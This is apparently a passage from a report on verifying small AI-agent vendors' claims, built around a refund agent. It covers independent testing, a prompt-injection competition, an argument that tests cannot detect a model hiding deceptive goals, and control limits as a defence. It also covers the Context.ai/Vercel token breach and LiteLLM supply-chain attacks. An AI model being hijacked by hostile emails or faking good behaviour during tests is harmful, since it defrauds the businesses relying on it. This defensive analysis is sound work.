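All these remedies guard against a vendor that slants its results, but an honest vendor's tests have a weakness too. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) studied this weakness in software written by AI agents. They gave a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 a written specification for a small web service and a few basic tests. The agent wrote the program, then wrote its own tests and worked until everything passed. A second copy of the same model, which had not seen the first copy's work, then wrote tests from the specification alone and added more after reading the program.

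The researchers then measured how many faults each set of tests could catch. They used three services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. They tested 46 faulty versions of these services, each with one planted error that the basic tests did not detect. They repeated the experiment five times and registered their two main hypotheses beforehand.

The builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the planted faults, and the second copy's tests caught 95.4%. The second copy's tests did better on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about six times in a thousand (*p* = 0.006 after a correction for testing two hypotheses).

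The builder had understood the rules and its programs were all correct, but it did not test some of the rules. For example, two of the planted faults tied information to a user's login session instead of to the user. The builder's tests caught neither fault in ten chances, while the second copy's tests caught them six times.

Gaps like these do no harm until something changes. The refund agent may correctly refuse refunds to a card that the customer did not use for the order, even though the vendor never wrote a test for this. When the vendor moves to a cheaper model, the agent may stop refusing, and the old tests will still pass.

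In this experiment, the extra independence required only a fresh conversation with the same model. Tests from another provider's model, GPT-5.5, caught only 85.1% of the faults, but because only one pair of models was compared, it is unclear whether the provider or the model's ability made the difference. A vendor with five employees could copy the method by giving a contractor or a fresh copy of a model only the retailer's written policy and asking for test cases. In the experiment, the second copy was also good at spotting unclear rules, raising at least one open question in 91.1% of runs when it worked from the specification alone.

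Independent tests can also be wrong. A release rule that required all the second copy's tests to pass would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Many of those tests failed only because the researchers' harness could not run them, but the rule would still have blocked eight correct programs after that problem was fixed. If an independent test fails, the buyer should find out whether the agent or the test was wrong.

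The experiment was small and used artificial faults. Only one model served as the builder, and the two sets of tests showed no difference on the equipment-loan service. The experiment also covered ordinary program code, which is easier to test than an agent that may answer the same email differently each time. The builder of an agent therefore has even more untested behaviour to worry about.

### Tests against attackers

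Tests of ordinary requests do not measure how well an agent resists hijacking. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a competition with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute in which people tried to hijack agents running on 13 models. Participants made more than 250,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model.

That is an average of more than 19,000 attempts per model, so a model that was hijacked once could still be very hard to hijack. To compare models, a buyer would need the share of attempts that worked on each. But if determined people can hijack agents on all 13 models, a five-person vendor that rents one of them is almost certainly wrong when it makes the common sales claim that its agent is "immune to prompt injection". It could more credibly claim that its agent can do little damage if hijacked.

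Many vendors test their agents against a fixed list of known attacks. If no attack succeeds, that supports a low failure rate only for similar attacks, whereas a real attacker can read the agent's reply, change the malicious email and send it again. If the vendor kept adjusting its guardrail until every attack on the list failed, the result mainly shows that the guardrail blocks those particular attacks.

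Work on cheating in tests suggests how much difference it makes when an attacker adapts to repairs. Wang and colleagues had their program attack each test again after it was repaired, and two of the tests needed up to three rounds before the program found no more ways to cheat. A vendor that stops after one round of repairs does not know what a second round would have found.

An attacker can also improve the odds just by sending more emails. If each hostile email has a chance *q* of working, the chance that at least one of *m* emails works is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*. With *q* at 0.75%, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 53% chance of success, and one who sends 400 has a 95% chance. This assumes that the attacker learns nothing from the failures. An ordinary error rate of 0.75% would give the retailer a predictable 75 wrong decisions in 10,000, but an attacker decides how many hostile emails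 to send.

An honest claim about attacks therefore has to give the success rate, how hard the attackers tried and when. The refund vendor might write:

> Between 4 and 15 May 2026, two outside testers spent 40 hours trying to make version 2.4 of the agent send money against the retailer's policy. They had read the agent's instructions and could revise each email after seeing the agent's response. Nine of their 1,200 emails (0.75%) worked, the first after three hours. A limit in the payment account capped each refund at $500. We have since changed the agent and have not repeated the test.

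Most vendors would be reluctant to publish this statement, but a retailer can act on it. Three hours of skilled work for $500 may not attract many thieves. If the first success had taken three minutes, or if the payment account had no limit, the same 0.75% would be alarming. The date matters because attackers keep finding new methods. The last sentence of the statement is also useful, because most vendors will fix whatever the testers found and then be tempted to describe the repaired agent as tested. Certifiers of agents also commission attack tests, and the same details are worth looking for in their reports.

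### Claims that tests cannot settle

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no amount of testing can verify some safety claims. Laws and official guidelines on AI increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or will not deceive the people in charge of it. A model that hides such a tendency during tests produces the same results as one that never had it, so testers cannot tell which kind they have, however many tests it passes.

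The paper's argument is narrower than its title suggests. According to the paper, tests often work well for limited claims that a tester can break into parts, such as claims about how robust a system is under specified conditions. "The agent follows the refund policy on emails like these" is such a claim, but "The agent would never work against its owner" is too broad to qualify.

For the harder claims, they want tests supplemented with evidence from inside the model, such as measurements of its internal activity that predict whether it is being deceptive. They concede that these methods are immature. A small vendor could not use them on a rented model anyway, because the provider does not give access to the model's internals.

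They consider the objection that well-designed tests can still usefully estimate how likely a failure is, as tests do for aircraft and medical devices. They reply that engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, while nobody has comparable knowledge of advanced AI.

A better objection comes from work on AI control, which aims to design limits that keep an agent's damage small even if its model is untrustworthy. The claim to verify is then about the limits, which a tester can check directly. Seth and Sankarapu answer that control covers only the risk that remains while the limits hold, and that laws often concern the model itself. That answer is fair for a regulator judging a model with millions of users, but the furniture retailer has less need to know what the model is really like. If its payment account rejects any refund above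 $500 and stops all refunds at $2,000 a day, the retailer can lose at most $2,000 a day in refunds, even if the agent faked good behavior in every test.

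## The Context.ai breach: limits on access that a buyer can check

Limits on what an agent can reach also protect a buyer when the vendor's own security fails. In early 2026 an attacker broke into Context.ai, a small company that sells AI agents, and used what the company held to get into Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for many businesses. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but one of its employees had signed up for a Context.ai product with a work Google account and chosen "Allow All" when prompted for permissions.

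The product's agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could act in a user's other applications. In February 2026 password-stealing malware infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) lists the employee's logins for Google Workspace and several developer tools among the stolen data. Hudson Rock, which sells data on such infections, has no other infection at Context.ai on record, and infers from this that the attacker got in with these logins.

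In March the attacker reached the servers that Context.ai rented from Amazon. According to the company's *Security Update* (2026), it stopped the intrusion, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one affected customer and shut the servers down. It learned only in April, after hearing from Vercel, that the attacker had probably also copied some users' access tokens. The attacker used one of those tokens to get into the Vercel employee's Google account. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker went from there to take over the employee's Vercel account, move into internal systems and read customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program needs to run, and they often include database passwords and keys to other services.

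Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April 2026. It first identified a limited group of affected customers, later found a few more, and closed the incident in October. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) at first dated the break-in to June 2024, then corrected this to February 2026, which reduced the estimated length of the attack from 22 months to about two. It also reports that OpenAI warned one Vercel customer about a leaked key on 10 April. According to the customer, that key had existed only at Vercel. If so, at least one stolen key was circulating nine days before Vercel told anyone to replace their keys.

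### Tokens and scopes

When a person connects an app to a Google account, a screen lists the permissions the app wants, which engineers call scopes. One scope might let the app read mail, another send it, and another change every file in the account. If the person agrees, Google issues the app an access token, a string of characters that gives the app the approved access, and a refresh token, which the app uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Agarwal explains in *What the Vercel Context AI Incident Means for You* that the app keeps both tokens on its own servers so that it can act for the user later. The standard for this process is called OAuth.

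A thief who copies an ordinary token can use it without the user's password or phone. Tokens often keep working after the user changes the password, and shutting down the vendor's servers doesn't cancel stolen copies, so someone has to revoke them.

However, the token can do only what its scopes allow. If the Vercel employee had let the tool access only the files they opened in it, the attacker would have got some slides and spreadsheets but probably not the account. Vercel has not explained exactly how the attacker got from the Google account into its systems, so an outsider can't tell which permission mattered most. Permissions inside Vercel mattered too. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading it back, and the attacker appears not to have obtained any variables marked this way. But customers had to turn on this protection for each variable.

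Vercel could check how much access Context.ai had without having to trust Context.ai. Google's admin console lists the outside apps that employees have connected, under "Manage Third-Party App Access", and an administrator can block any that the company hasn't approved. Context.ai wrote that Vercel's settings "appear to have allowed" the broad grant. Context.ai had a reason to share the blame, but the grant could not have gone through unless the settings allowed it. Even a good compliance report on Context.ai would not have covered a permission that one person at Vercel had granted.

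### The refund agent's worst day

The furniture retailer can use its own settings as evidence in the same way. Suppose it keeps $150,000 in its payment account and the refund agent can handle one email a minute. Someone might hijack the agent by email or steal the vendor's key to the payment account, as the attacker stole tokens from Context.ai. In the worst case, fraudulent refunds go through until a limit stops them or the money runs out.

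| Limits on refunds | Most the retailer can lose in a day if someone hijacks the agent | Most it can lose if someone steals the vendor's key |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| $500 per refund, set in the payment account | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| $500 per refund and $2,000 a day, set in the vendor's software | $2,000 | $150,000 |
| $500 per refund and $2,000 a day, set in the payment account | $2,000 | $2,000 |

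A limit per refund barely helps by itself, because 300 refunds of $500 would empty the account in five hours. The daily limit provides nearly all the protection, but only if a thief can't bypass it. A thief with the vendor's key can bypass a limit in the vendor's software by sending refunds straight to the payment company. The $2,000 in the third row applies only if the vendor enforces its limit in ordinary code. If the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, a hijacker may persuade the agent to ignore it.

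If a retailer's payment service doesn't offer a daily limit on refunds, the retailer could pay them from a separate account and top it up with $2,000 each morning. It could also allow refunds only to the card that paid for the order. That would stop most strangers from getting refunds, but a thief could still buy a wardrobe, keep it and email to ask for a refund.

The total loss depends on both the daily limit and how long a theft goes unnoticed. The retailer gets about 27 refund requests a day. If 12 of them end in refunds averaging $100, legitimate refunds use $1,200 of the $2,000 limit, and a thief can take the other $800 each day without exceeding it. Over 90 days that comes to $72,000. If an employee compares refunds with returned goods every week, the thief gets at most $5,600 before someone notices. The employee should use the payment company's records, because whoever controls the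 vendor's servers may be able to alter the vendor's records.

### Which limits the buyer can enforce

The retailer can give the refund agent a separate mail account for returns, read-only access to orders, and a payment key that can issue refunds but not change the limits. The separate mail account matters because a thief with the agent's token could read any mail the agent can. If that included the IT manager's mail, the thief could ask other services to send password-reset links there.

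Buyers can enforce many limits themselves instead of relying on the vendor's promise. For example, a retailer can have its payment company hold each large refund until an employee releases it. If the vendor's software shows the "Approve" button but also holds a key that can issue refunds without approval, the retailer has only a promise that the key won't be used that way. Similarly, the retailer can give the agent read-only access rather than trust the vendor never to edit orders. Read-only access still lets the agent copy customers' names and addresses to the vendor's servers, though, and the retailer must trust the vendor about what happens to them there.

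Tokens that expire quickly are less useful to a thief, but an attacker who stays on the vendor's servers can keep collecting new ones. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US standards agency, recommends also tying tokens to a secret key, so that someone who copies only the token cannot use it. It also warns companies against letting agents log in as employees. If the refund agent uses a clerk's account, the records cannot show whether the clerk or the agent sent a refund.

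A vendor can make all of this easy to check by listing each permission the agent needs, the reason for it and a test. An employee could use the agent's key on dummy orders to try a refund of $501, a fifth refund of $500 in one day, a change to an order, and a change to the daily limit. All four attempts should fail. The tests take less than an hour, and they need no programmer if the vendor supplies a simple form. They require little work from the vendor beyond making its agent run on narrow permissions.

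Narrow permissions limit the harm to the retailer if it misjudges a vendor. They don't reveal which vendors are careful in the way that Spence's signals do, because a careless vendor can ask for the same permissions. But if a vendor insists on full access to the mail system for an agent that answers one inbox, the retailer can infer that the vendor either hasn't done the work to narrow the agent's access or wants the data for another purpose.

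### What tight limits cost and miss

Limits make an agent less useful. In the week after a big sale, the retailer's legitimate refunds might double to $2,400 a day. The agent would then stop at $2,000, and about four customers a day would have to wait for a person. That delay is worth accepting to protect $150,000, and the retailer can raise the limit for the week. Limits would do much more to reduce the usefulness of a general office assistant like the Context.ai product, which is useful because it can draw on a person's files and applications. Limits on access suit agents with a narrow job, so a small vendor that wants to offer this kind of evidence has a reason to build a narrow agent.

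It can also be hard to know in advance which permissions an agent will need. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how a company can keep permissions to a minimum when it cannot fully predict what the agent will do. For a refund agent, the trial on old emails that checks its accuracy can also help show which permissions it needs. The retailer copies the emails and orders into a separate account, removes the card details and starts the agent with the fewest permissions that might work. If the agent gets through the trial without permission to edit orders, it doesn't need that permission.

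Asking a person to approve every action is a poor substitute for limits on the agent's access. An employee who approves 12 correct refunds a day may stop reading the requests by the second week. NIST compares this problem to a trick in which attackers flood someone with login prompts until the person taps "approve" to stop them. Approval works better if it is rare, for instance only for refunds over $300.

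A more serious objection is that an agent can do harm within its permissions. If it refunds $400 for a wardrobe on day 31, the payment account records an ordinary refund. If it sends one customer's address to another, it has used only its permission to answer mail. Limits on access cap the damage from such mistakes but don't make them less frequent, so the retailer still needs test results to estimate how often they happen. NIST adds that even an agent with narrow permissions may get more access by exploiting a security flaw or using a password that someone left in a file. The limits therefore also depend on how well the retailer fixes security flaws and protects its passwords.

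Finally, buyers may never check the access they have granted. Trend Micro observes that companies rarely audit an app's access after first approving it, though it gives no figures. Vercel, a technology company with its own security team, missed this grant. A furniture retailer with one IT manager is unlikely to catch more by promising to review permissions every month. It would do better to change the setting in Google's console once so that employees need approval to connect new apps. That setting keeps working even if everyone forgets about it, and so does a limit in the payment account.

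Context.ai's business customers had stronger protection because their version of the product ran inside their own systems. Context.ai reported that the break-in did not affect that version. Few companies the size of the furniture retailer could run an agent that way.

### Standards for agent identity

Standards already exist for most of these limits, but engineers have not agreed on how to apply them to agents. A payment company needs to know which agent is making a request, whom it is acting for and what that person allowed it to do. If the agent hands part of its job to another agent, the second should get fewer permissions. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes giving every agent its own short-lived identity instead of a permanent account like an employee's.

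NIST opened its work in January with a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues followed in February. It names existing standards that might suit agents, including OAuth, but consists largely of questions, such as how to make an agent's logs tamper-proof and how to limit the damage after a hijacking. It covers agents that a company uses internally, where the company has more control, and leaves "external agents from untrusted sources" for later. A retailer that rents an agent running on a five-person company's servers is close to the boundary between these two categories.

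The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In September NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which are directly relevant to thefts like the one at Context.ai. In October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out principles for designing such systems.

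The main product will be a practical guide, with examples that NIST's cybersecurity center (the NCCoE) builds in its laboratories from commercial software. By November 2026 the project was still at the planning stage. Its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's new term for AI), had a summary of the comments and a collection of resources, but no project description yet. The question is just as open among the engineers who write the internet's technical standards. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that it came up repeatedly at their meeting in San Francisco, and that much of the discussion concerned problems they had worked on for decades.

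NIST has not written a standard for agent identity, so a vendor that advertises its agent as meeting one is wrong. The vendor can truthfully say that the agent uses OAuth and asks for two named permissions, and the retailer's IT manager can confirm this in the admin console in about a minute.

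## The LiteLLM compromise: records of where software came from

A vendor's agent also contains software that other people wrote, and an attacker who tampers with that software can get into the vendor's systems. LiteLLM, a free package maintained by a small company called BerriAI, lets a program send requests to more than 100 language models through one interface. The refund agent's vendor might use it to switch between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. On 24 March 2026, attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages.

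LiteLLM's *Security Update* traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner the company ran when building its software. Attackers had poisoned Trivy five days earlier, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's build script always installed the newest Trivy without checking it. The attackers got LiteLLM's publishing credentials this way and uploaded their own files straight to PyPI, bypassing the company's normal release process and leaving the source code on GitHub unchanged.

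The poisoned versions searched each computer for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's. They could have taken every client retailer's payment key from the refund agent's vendor, but a $2,000 daily limit in a retailer's own payment account would still have applied.

The malware was discovered because of a bug that made it keep launching copies of itself. An engineer's computer ran out of memory soon after LiteLLM was installed, and his company, FutureSearch, made the first report to PyPI, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Without the bug, the malware might have stayed on PyPI much longer.

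### How far it spread

LiteLLM wrote that the poisoned versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and PyPI is the better source because it runs the site. According to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, a Google investigation found that people could have installed the poisoned versions for more than six hours.

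PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the 152 minutes of the attack, so nearly half of the installs in that time fetched a compromised version. Most of these downloads came from automated systems set to take the newest version.

Nobody knows how many organisations lost secrets. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* reported an early estimate of about 500,000 stolen credentials. The security firm CloudSEK later linked more than 2,500 organisations to the attack, using about 434,000 items. CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* describes these items as build pipelines, but CyberExperts (2026) describes them as captured files from the wider Trivy campaign. CyberExperts also warns that the 2,500 organisations are not confirmed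 victims.

### Lists of components

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components in a product and their versions. Free tools can generate one each time a vendor builds its software, usually in one of two standard formats, SPDX or CycloneDX.

The morning after the LiteLLM attack, every vendor had to find out whether it had run version 1.82.8, and an SBOM would have helped. Some vendors had never chosen LiteLLM, because another package, such as an agent framework, had installed it. A list from January would not have covered later builds, so a vendor needs to save a new SBOM with every build. An SBOM would not have stopped the attack, because "litellm 1.82.8" looked like any other release. LiteLLM's own SBOM would probably have left out Trivy, which ran only during the build, because an SBOM usually covers only what ships in the product.

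A lock file gives more protection. It records the exact version of each component and its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the component's contents. If anyone changes the component, the hash no longer matches and the installer rejects it. A vendor whose lock file named version 1.82.6 would not have received the poisoned versions, even if nobody checked anything that day. The official LiteLLM container image, which bundles the program with everything it needs to run, was unaffected by the March attack because its build used fixed versions.

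A vendor still has to update its lock file sometimes, and could do so while a malicious release is available. PyPI therefore also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any release less than, say, three days old. A cooldown delays urgent security fixes too, so the vendor needs a way to let those through. It also relies on somebody else finding the malware before the cooldown ends. In March, an engineer who had installed the new version found it.

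### Signatures and provenance records

Sigstore is a free system for signing software without a permanent signing key that somebody could steal. The build system proves its identity, for example as the release workflow in a particular GitHub repository. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key and expires within minutes. The build system signs the file and discards the key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log from which nobody can delete an entry unnoticed.

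If LiteLLM had signed its PyPI releases this way, the files the attackers uploaded in March would have lacked the usual signature, because the company's release workflow never built them. An installer that required the signature would have rejected them. Without that requirement, someone would have had to notice the missing signature, and few people check. A company can also watch the log for signatures it did not make, but that would not have helped in March because the attackers did not sign as LiteLLM.

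A signature shows who signed a file. A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and which build system produced it. A framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets three levels for how hard these records are to fake:

- At level 1, a record exists, but the vendor may have written it without signing it.
- At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record.
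- At level 3, the service also isolates each build from others and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps.

The March attackers could have written a level 1 record themselves, but a level 2 record for their files would have had to come from the build service. A user who required one from LiteLLM's usual workflow would therefore have rejected the upload. Level 3 also guards against a poisoned tool forging the record from inside a build, where Trivy ran. It does not stop such a tool from stealing other passwords the build can read or tampering with the software.

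### Publishing without a stored password

The attackers needed LiteLLM's publishing token, a password that worked until somebody revoked it. PyPI offers an alternative called Trusted Publishing, in which a project names the one workflow that may publish its releases and PyPI gives that workflow a token that expires quickly. If LiteLLM had used this and deleted its old tokens, the attackers would have had no permanent token to steal. This protection doesn't require users to check anything, which makes it the most useful of these tools for preventing an attack like the one in March. LiteLLM would still have had to run the scanner separately from the publishing step, because a compromised program in that step could also request a token.

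In October, attackers took over a LiteLLM developer's account and used it to publish a malicious package. LiteLLM later adopted Trusted Publishing, which Mozilla.ai already used for a competing package. Mozilla.ai advertised the benefit in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, writing that an attacker who took over a developer's account could not use it to publish a malicious package.

### Malware with a genuine signature

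By October 2026, LiteLLM had Trusted Publishing, signed container images and a separate repository for releases (Park, 2026, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*). These measures did not stop the second attack. LiteLLM said that on 21 October its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains how the attack happened. In May the company accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running agents. Staff noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of the company's account. The attacker used that token to steal two engineers' tokens, then tried to change the release process. When the change was not approved, the attacker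 used the owner's token to switch off the protections.

*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the attacker then made the pipeline take its source code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of BerriAI/litellm. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to ship fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule anyway.

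PyPI froze the release after an hour and 43 minutes. According to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, the security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, and the attacker was trying out stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload.

Users who checked the signature on the container image would have found it valid, because LiteLLM's real pipeline had made it. Any provenance record from that pipeline would have been genuine too. If the record named only the workflow that ran, it would have looked normal. If it also named the repository that supplied the code, that name would have had an extra hyphen, which a person could easily miss. An automated comparison with the expected name would have caught the difference, but somebody would have had to set it up in advance.

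In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with Sigstore's short-lived keys. This protects against theft of the key, but it would not have prevented the October release, because the attacker didn't need to steal it. Provenance shows where code came from, and malicious or faulty code can come from a legitimate source. If the vendor's engineer introduces a bug that approves refunds on day 31, the agent's signature and provenance record will still be valid.

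### Rebuilding the software to check it

A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code and tools gets a byte-for-byte identical file. An outsider can then rebuild a release and compare hashes without trusting the vendor's build system. This check would have exposed the poisoned releases in both March and October, because the public source code contained no malware in either case. But someone would have had to do the rebuild, and it would have protected the first users only if it was finished before they installed the release.

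After the March attack, LiteLLM made a simpler comparison between the contents of its last 20 PyPI releases and the source code on GitHub, and found that they all matched. An outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed the work, according to LiteLLM (2026).

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) makes a similar comparison for the October release. The source package on PyPI did not match the version LiteLLM had labelled 1.107.0 on GitHub. It was closest to a later version, with edits to five files. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in earlier, legitimate releases. The fifth added one line that made the build include a folder of malware.

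This check works well only if builds are reproducible. If every legitimate release differs slightly from its source, through harmless edits like these, an automatic comparison raises an alarm each time and people learn to ignore it. Making a build reproducible means removing sources of variation, such as the build time or compiler version. That can take a small team weeks for a complicated product, but much less time for a few hundred lines of Python.

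### A component record for an agent

An ordinary SBOM for the refund agent would list LiteLLM and a few dozen other packages. It would probably leave out most of what determines whether the agent follows the refund policy, including the instructions that the vendor gives the model. The vendor could add these to the record:

| Component | What the refund agent's record should state |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider, the exact dated version and the settings |
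| Prompts | A hash of the agent's instructions, and the date of the retailer's policy that they include |
| Tools | Each action the agent can take, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, with its permissions and limits |
| Guardrails | The name and version of each, what it blocks, and what happens if it stops working |
| Connected services | The payment company, the mail service, the hosting company and any software that passes requests to the model |

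Both SPDX and CycloneDX can describe AI models as well as ordinary software. The hash lets a vendor commit to its instructions without revealing them. If the retailer disputes a refund months later, the vendor can reveal the instructions, and the retailer can check that they match the hash it received. The vendor should put the same record at the top of its test results, so the retailer can see whether the tests covered the agent it is using.

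The software between the agent and the model belongs in the record because it can change what the model receives. In July 2026, two LiteLLM versions moved some of the instructions in users' requests to a different place before passing them on. People who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, through an Amazon service still got correct answers, but the service could no longer reuse earlier work, and some customers' daily spending doubled or tripled. Those customers had not changed their prompts, so without a record of the LiteLLM version they would have had trouble finding the cause.

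Guardrails can also cause problems. In March, a few days before the first attack, LiteLLM found that if a customer's guardrail returned the whole request it had checked, LiteLLM could copy passwords from that request into its logs. A record containing only "guardrails: yes" would not help a vendor work out whether this problem affected its product.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

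A vendor can lock a software package to a hash because it has the file. It never receives a copy of a rented model, so it can record only the provider's name for the model. Some names always point to the provider's newest version. A name that refers to a dated version is better, but the vendor still has to trust that the provider keeps running the same model under that name, with the same filters. Providers also retire old versions, so the vendor cannot use one forever.

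The second difference is that an agent may answer the same email differently each time. Setting a model to choose its most likely next word reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it. Testers can compare two builds of a program to confirm that it is unchanged, but for an agent they have to compare failure rates, because comparing two replies isn't enough.

Suppose the vendor reruns 200 saved emails every week, and the agent has been getting 0.07% of such requests wrong. If the provider changes something and the rate rises to 2%, the chance that at least one of the 200 emails fails in the next weekly run is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If the rate rises only to 0.3%, the chance is about 45%. Even with no change, there is a 13% chance of at least one failure, so a single failure is weak evidence that the agent has got worse.

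On 10,000 requests a year, the larger rise would mean about 200 wrong refunds instead of 7, and the smaller rise would mean about 30. The weekly run would catch the larger rise, which matters more. At the earlier estimate of 23 cents a task, weekly runs would cost about $2,400 a year. Nightly runs would cost nearly $17,000, more than half of what the careful vendor earns from five customers.

### What a vendor can borrow from its model provider

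A small vendor can fairly cite its model provider's safety report for a claim about the model itself, such as how often the model gave dangerous chemical instructions when testers asked for them. The vendor must use the same version with similar settings, and should check whether the provider tested the model with extra filters that the vendor's account lacks.

The vendor cannot base a claim about its agent on the provider's test results. Suppose the provider reports that hidden instructions hijacked its model in 1% of attempts. The refund agent's rate might be lower, because it never opens attachments, or higher, because its prompt tells it to keep angry customers happy.

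A model's bad safety results are more likely than its good ones to apply to an agent built on it. If the provider reports that its model is easy to hijack, the retailer should assume the agent is too, unless the vendor can show what it has added to prevent this.

A vendor could describe its evidence in three sentences: "Our provider tested this version of the model for resistance to hidden instructions. It did not test our agent. Our own test results are attached." Producing the results for the third sentence takes most of the work, and a vendor that has only the provider's report should leave that sentence out.

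### What the records cost and whom they help

The tools for component lists, lock files, cooldowns, Trusted Publishing and Sigstore signing are free, and one engineer could probably set them all up in a few days, for far less than the $30,000 audit in the earlier example. Outside help costs more. After the March attack, LiteLLM brought in Google's Mandiant team to investigate and Veria Labs to audit its code, and it began paying people who reported serious flaws. It later got a place in a free programme that the security firm Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI to strengthen open-source software, but a five-person vendor can't count on getting one.

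The harder part is keeping up the routine. Cancelling the leaked key in May would have taken minutes and blocked the route the attacker used in October. Keeping the office device in the approval process would have slowed LiteLLM's releases in a busy week. LiteLLM had obtained compliance badges through a startup called Delve, but these didn't ensure that it cancelled the leaked key.

The tools are free, so even a careless vendor can easily produce an SBOM, and having one is weak evidence of care. The retailer learns more by asking a question the vendor can answer only with good records, such as which version of LiteLLM, if any, the agent was running on 24 March and 21 October, and which keys the vendor replaced afterwards. A vendor that saves a component list with every build can reply the same day. When attackers poisoned the Python package of the model provider Mistral in May 2026, LiteLLM's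 developers could tell users that LiteLLM did not contain it.

A dishonest vendor could still make up its answer, because the agent runs on the vendor's servers and proving to an outsider which code is running there takes special hardware. But the retailer can check part of the answer itself. If the vendor ran a poisoned version and claims it replaced the retailer's payment key on 22 October, the retailer can check its payment account for the current key's creation date and whether the old key still works.

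## Proof-of-Guardrail and Attestable Audits: evidence signed by hardware

Hardware attestation makes it much harder for a vendor to run a different program from the one it describes, or to make up a log for a test it never ran. The vendor runs its program in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area that runs code its operator cannot alter, and the company behind the enclave signs a statement identifying the code that ran. Phones already use enclaves to guard fingerprints and encryption keys, and large cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing".

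### How the signed statement works

Suppose the refund vendor publishes the source code of a program that checks each refund, and wants to prove that it really runs that program. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure, which engineers call remote attestation:

1. When the program loads, the enclave computes a hash of it. Any change to the program changes the hash.
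2. The program reads a customer's email and produces a decision. It then computes a second hash from the email and the decision together.
3. The platform signs a document that contains both hashes, using a key that the vendor cannot reach. For Amazon's Nitro Enclaves the signature traces back to Amazon, and for Intel's TDX chips to Intel.
4. The retailer gets the email, the decision and the signed document, and checks that everything matches.

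To know which program hash to expect, the retailer has to build the published code itself, so the build must be reproducible. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, also put a challenge in the document, such as a random number that the person asking for proof has just chosen. Each check rules out a different kind of cheating:

| What the retailer checks | What a match rules out | What can still be wrong |
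|---|---|---|
| The platform's signature | The vendor wrote or edited the document | Someone broke the enclave or stole a signing key |
| The program's hash | The vendor ran a modified program | The published program has a flaw |
| The hash of the email and decision | The vendor changed the decision later, or attached the proof to another email | The decision breaks the refund policy |
| The random number | The vendor reused an old document | The vendor switched programs afterwards |

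According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a matching hash is evidence only that a genuine enclave started with the approved software. The hash stays the same if someone exploits a security flaw to take over that software while it runs. The evidence also depends on an up-to-date list of approved hashes, since an old list may include a version with a known flaw.

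### Proof that a guardrail ran

Many vendors say that a guardrail checks their agent's work, but customers cannot see whether the vendor has switched it off. A vendor could let them check by publishing all its code, but competitors could then copy the agent. In March 2026, Jin and colleagues at Sahara AI and the University of Southern California described a way for customers to check without the vendor revealing all its code.

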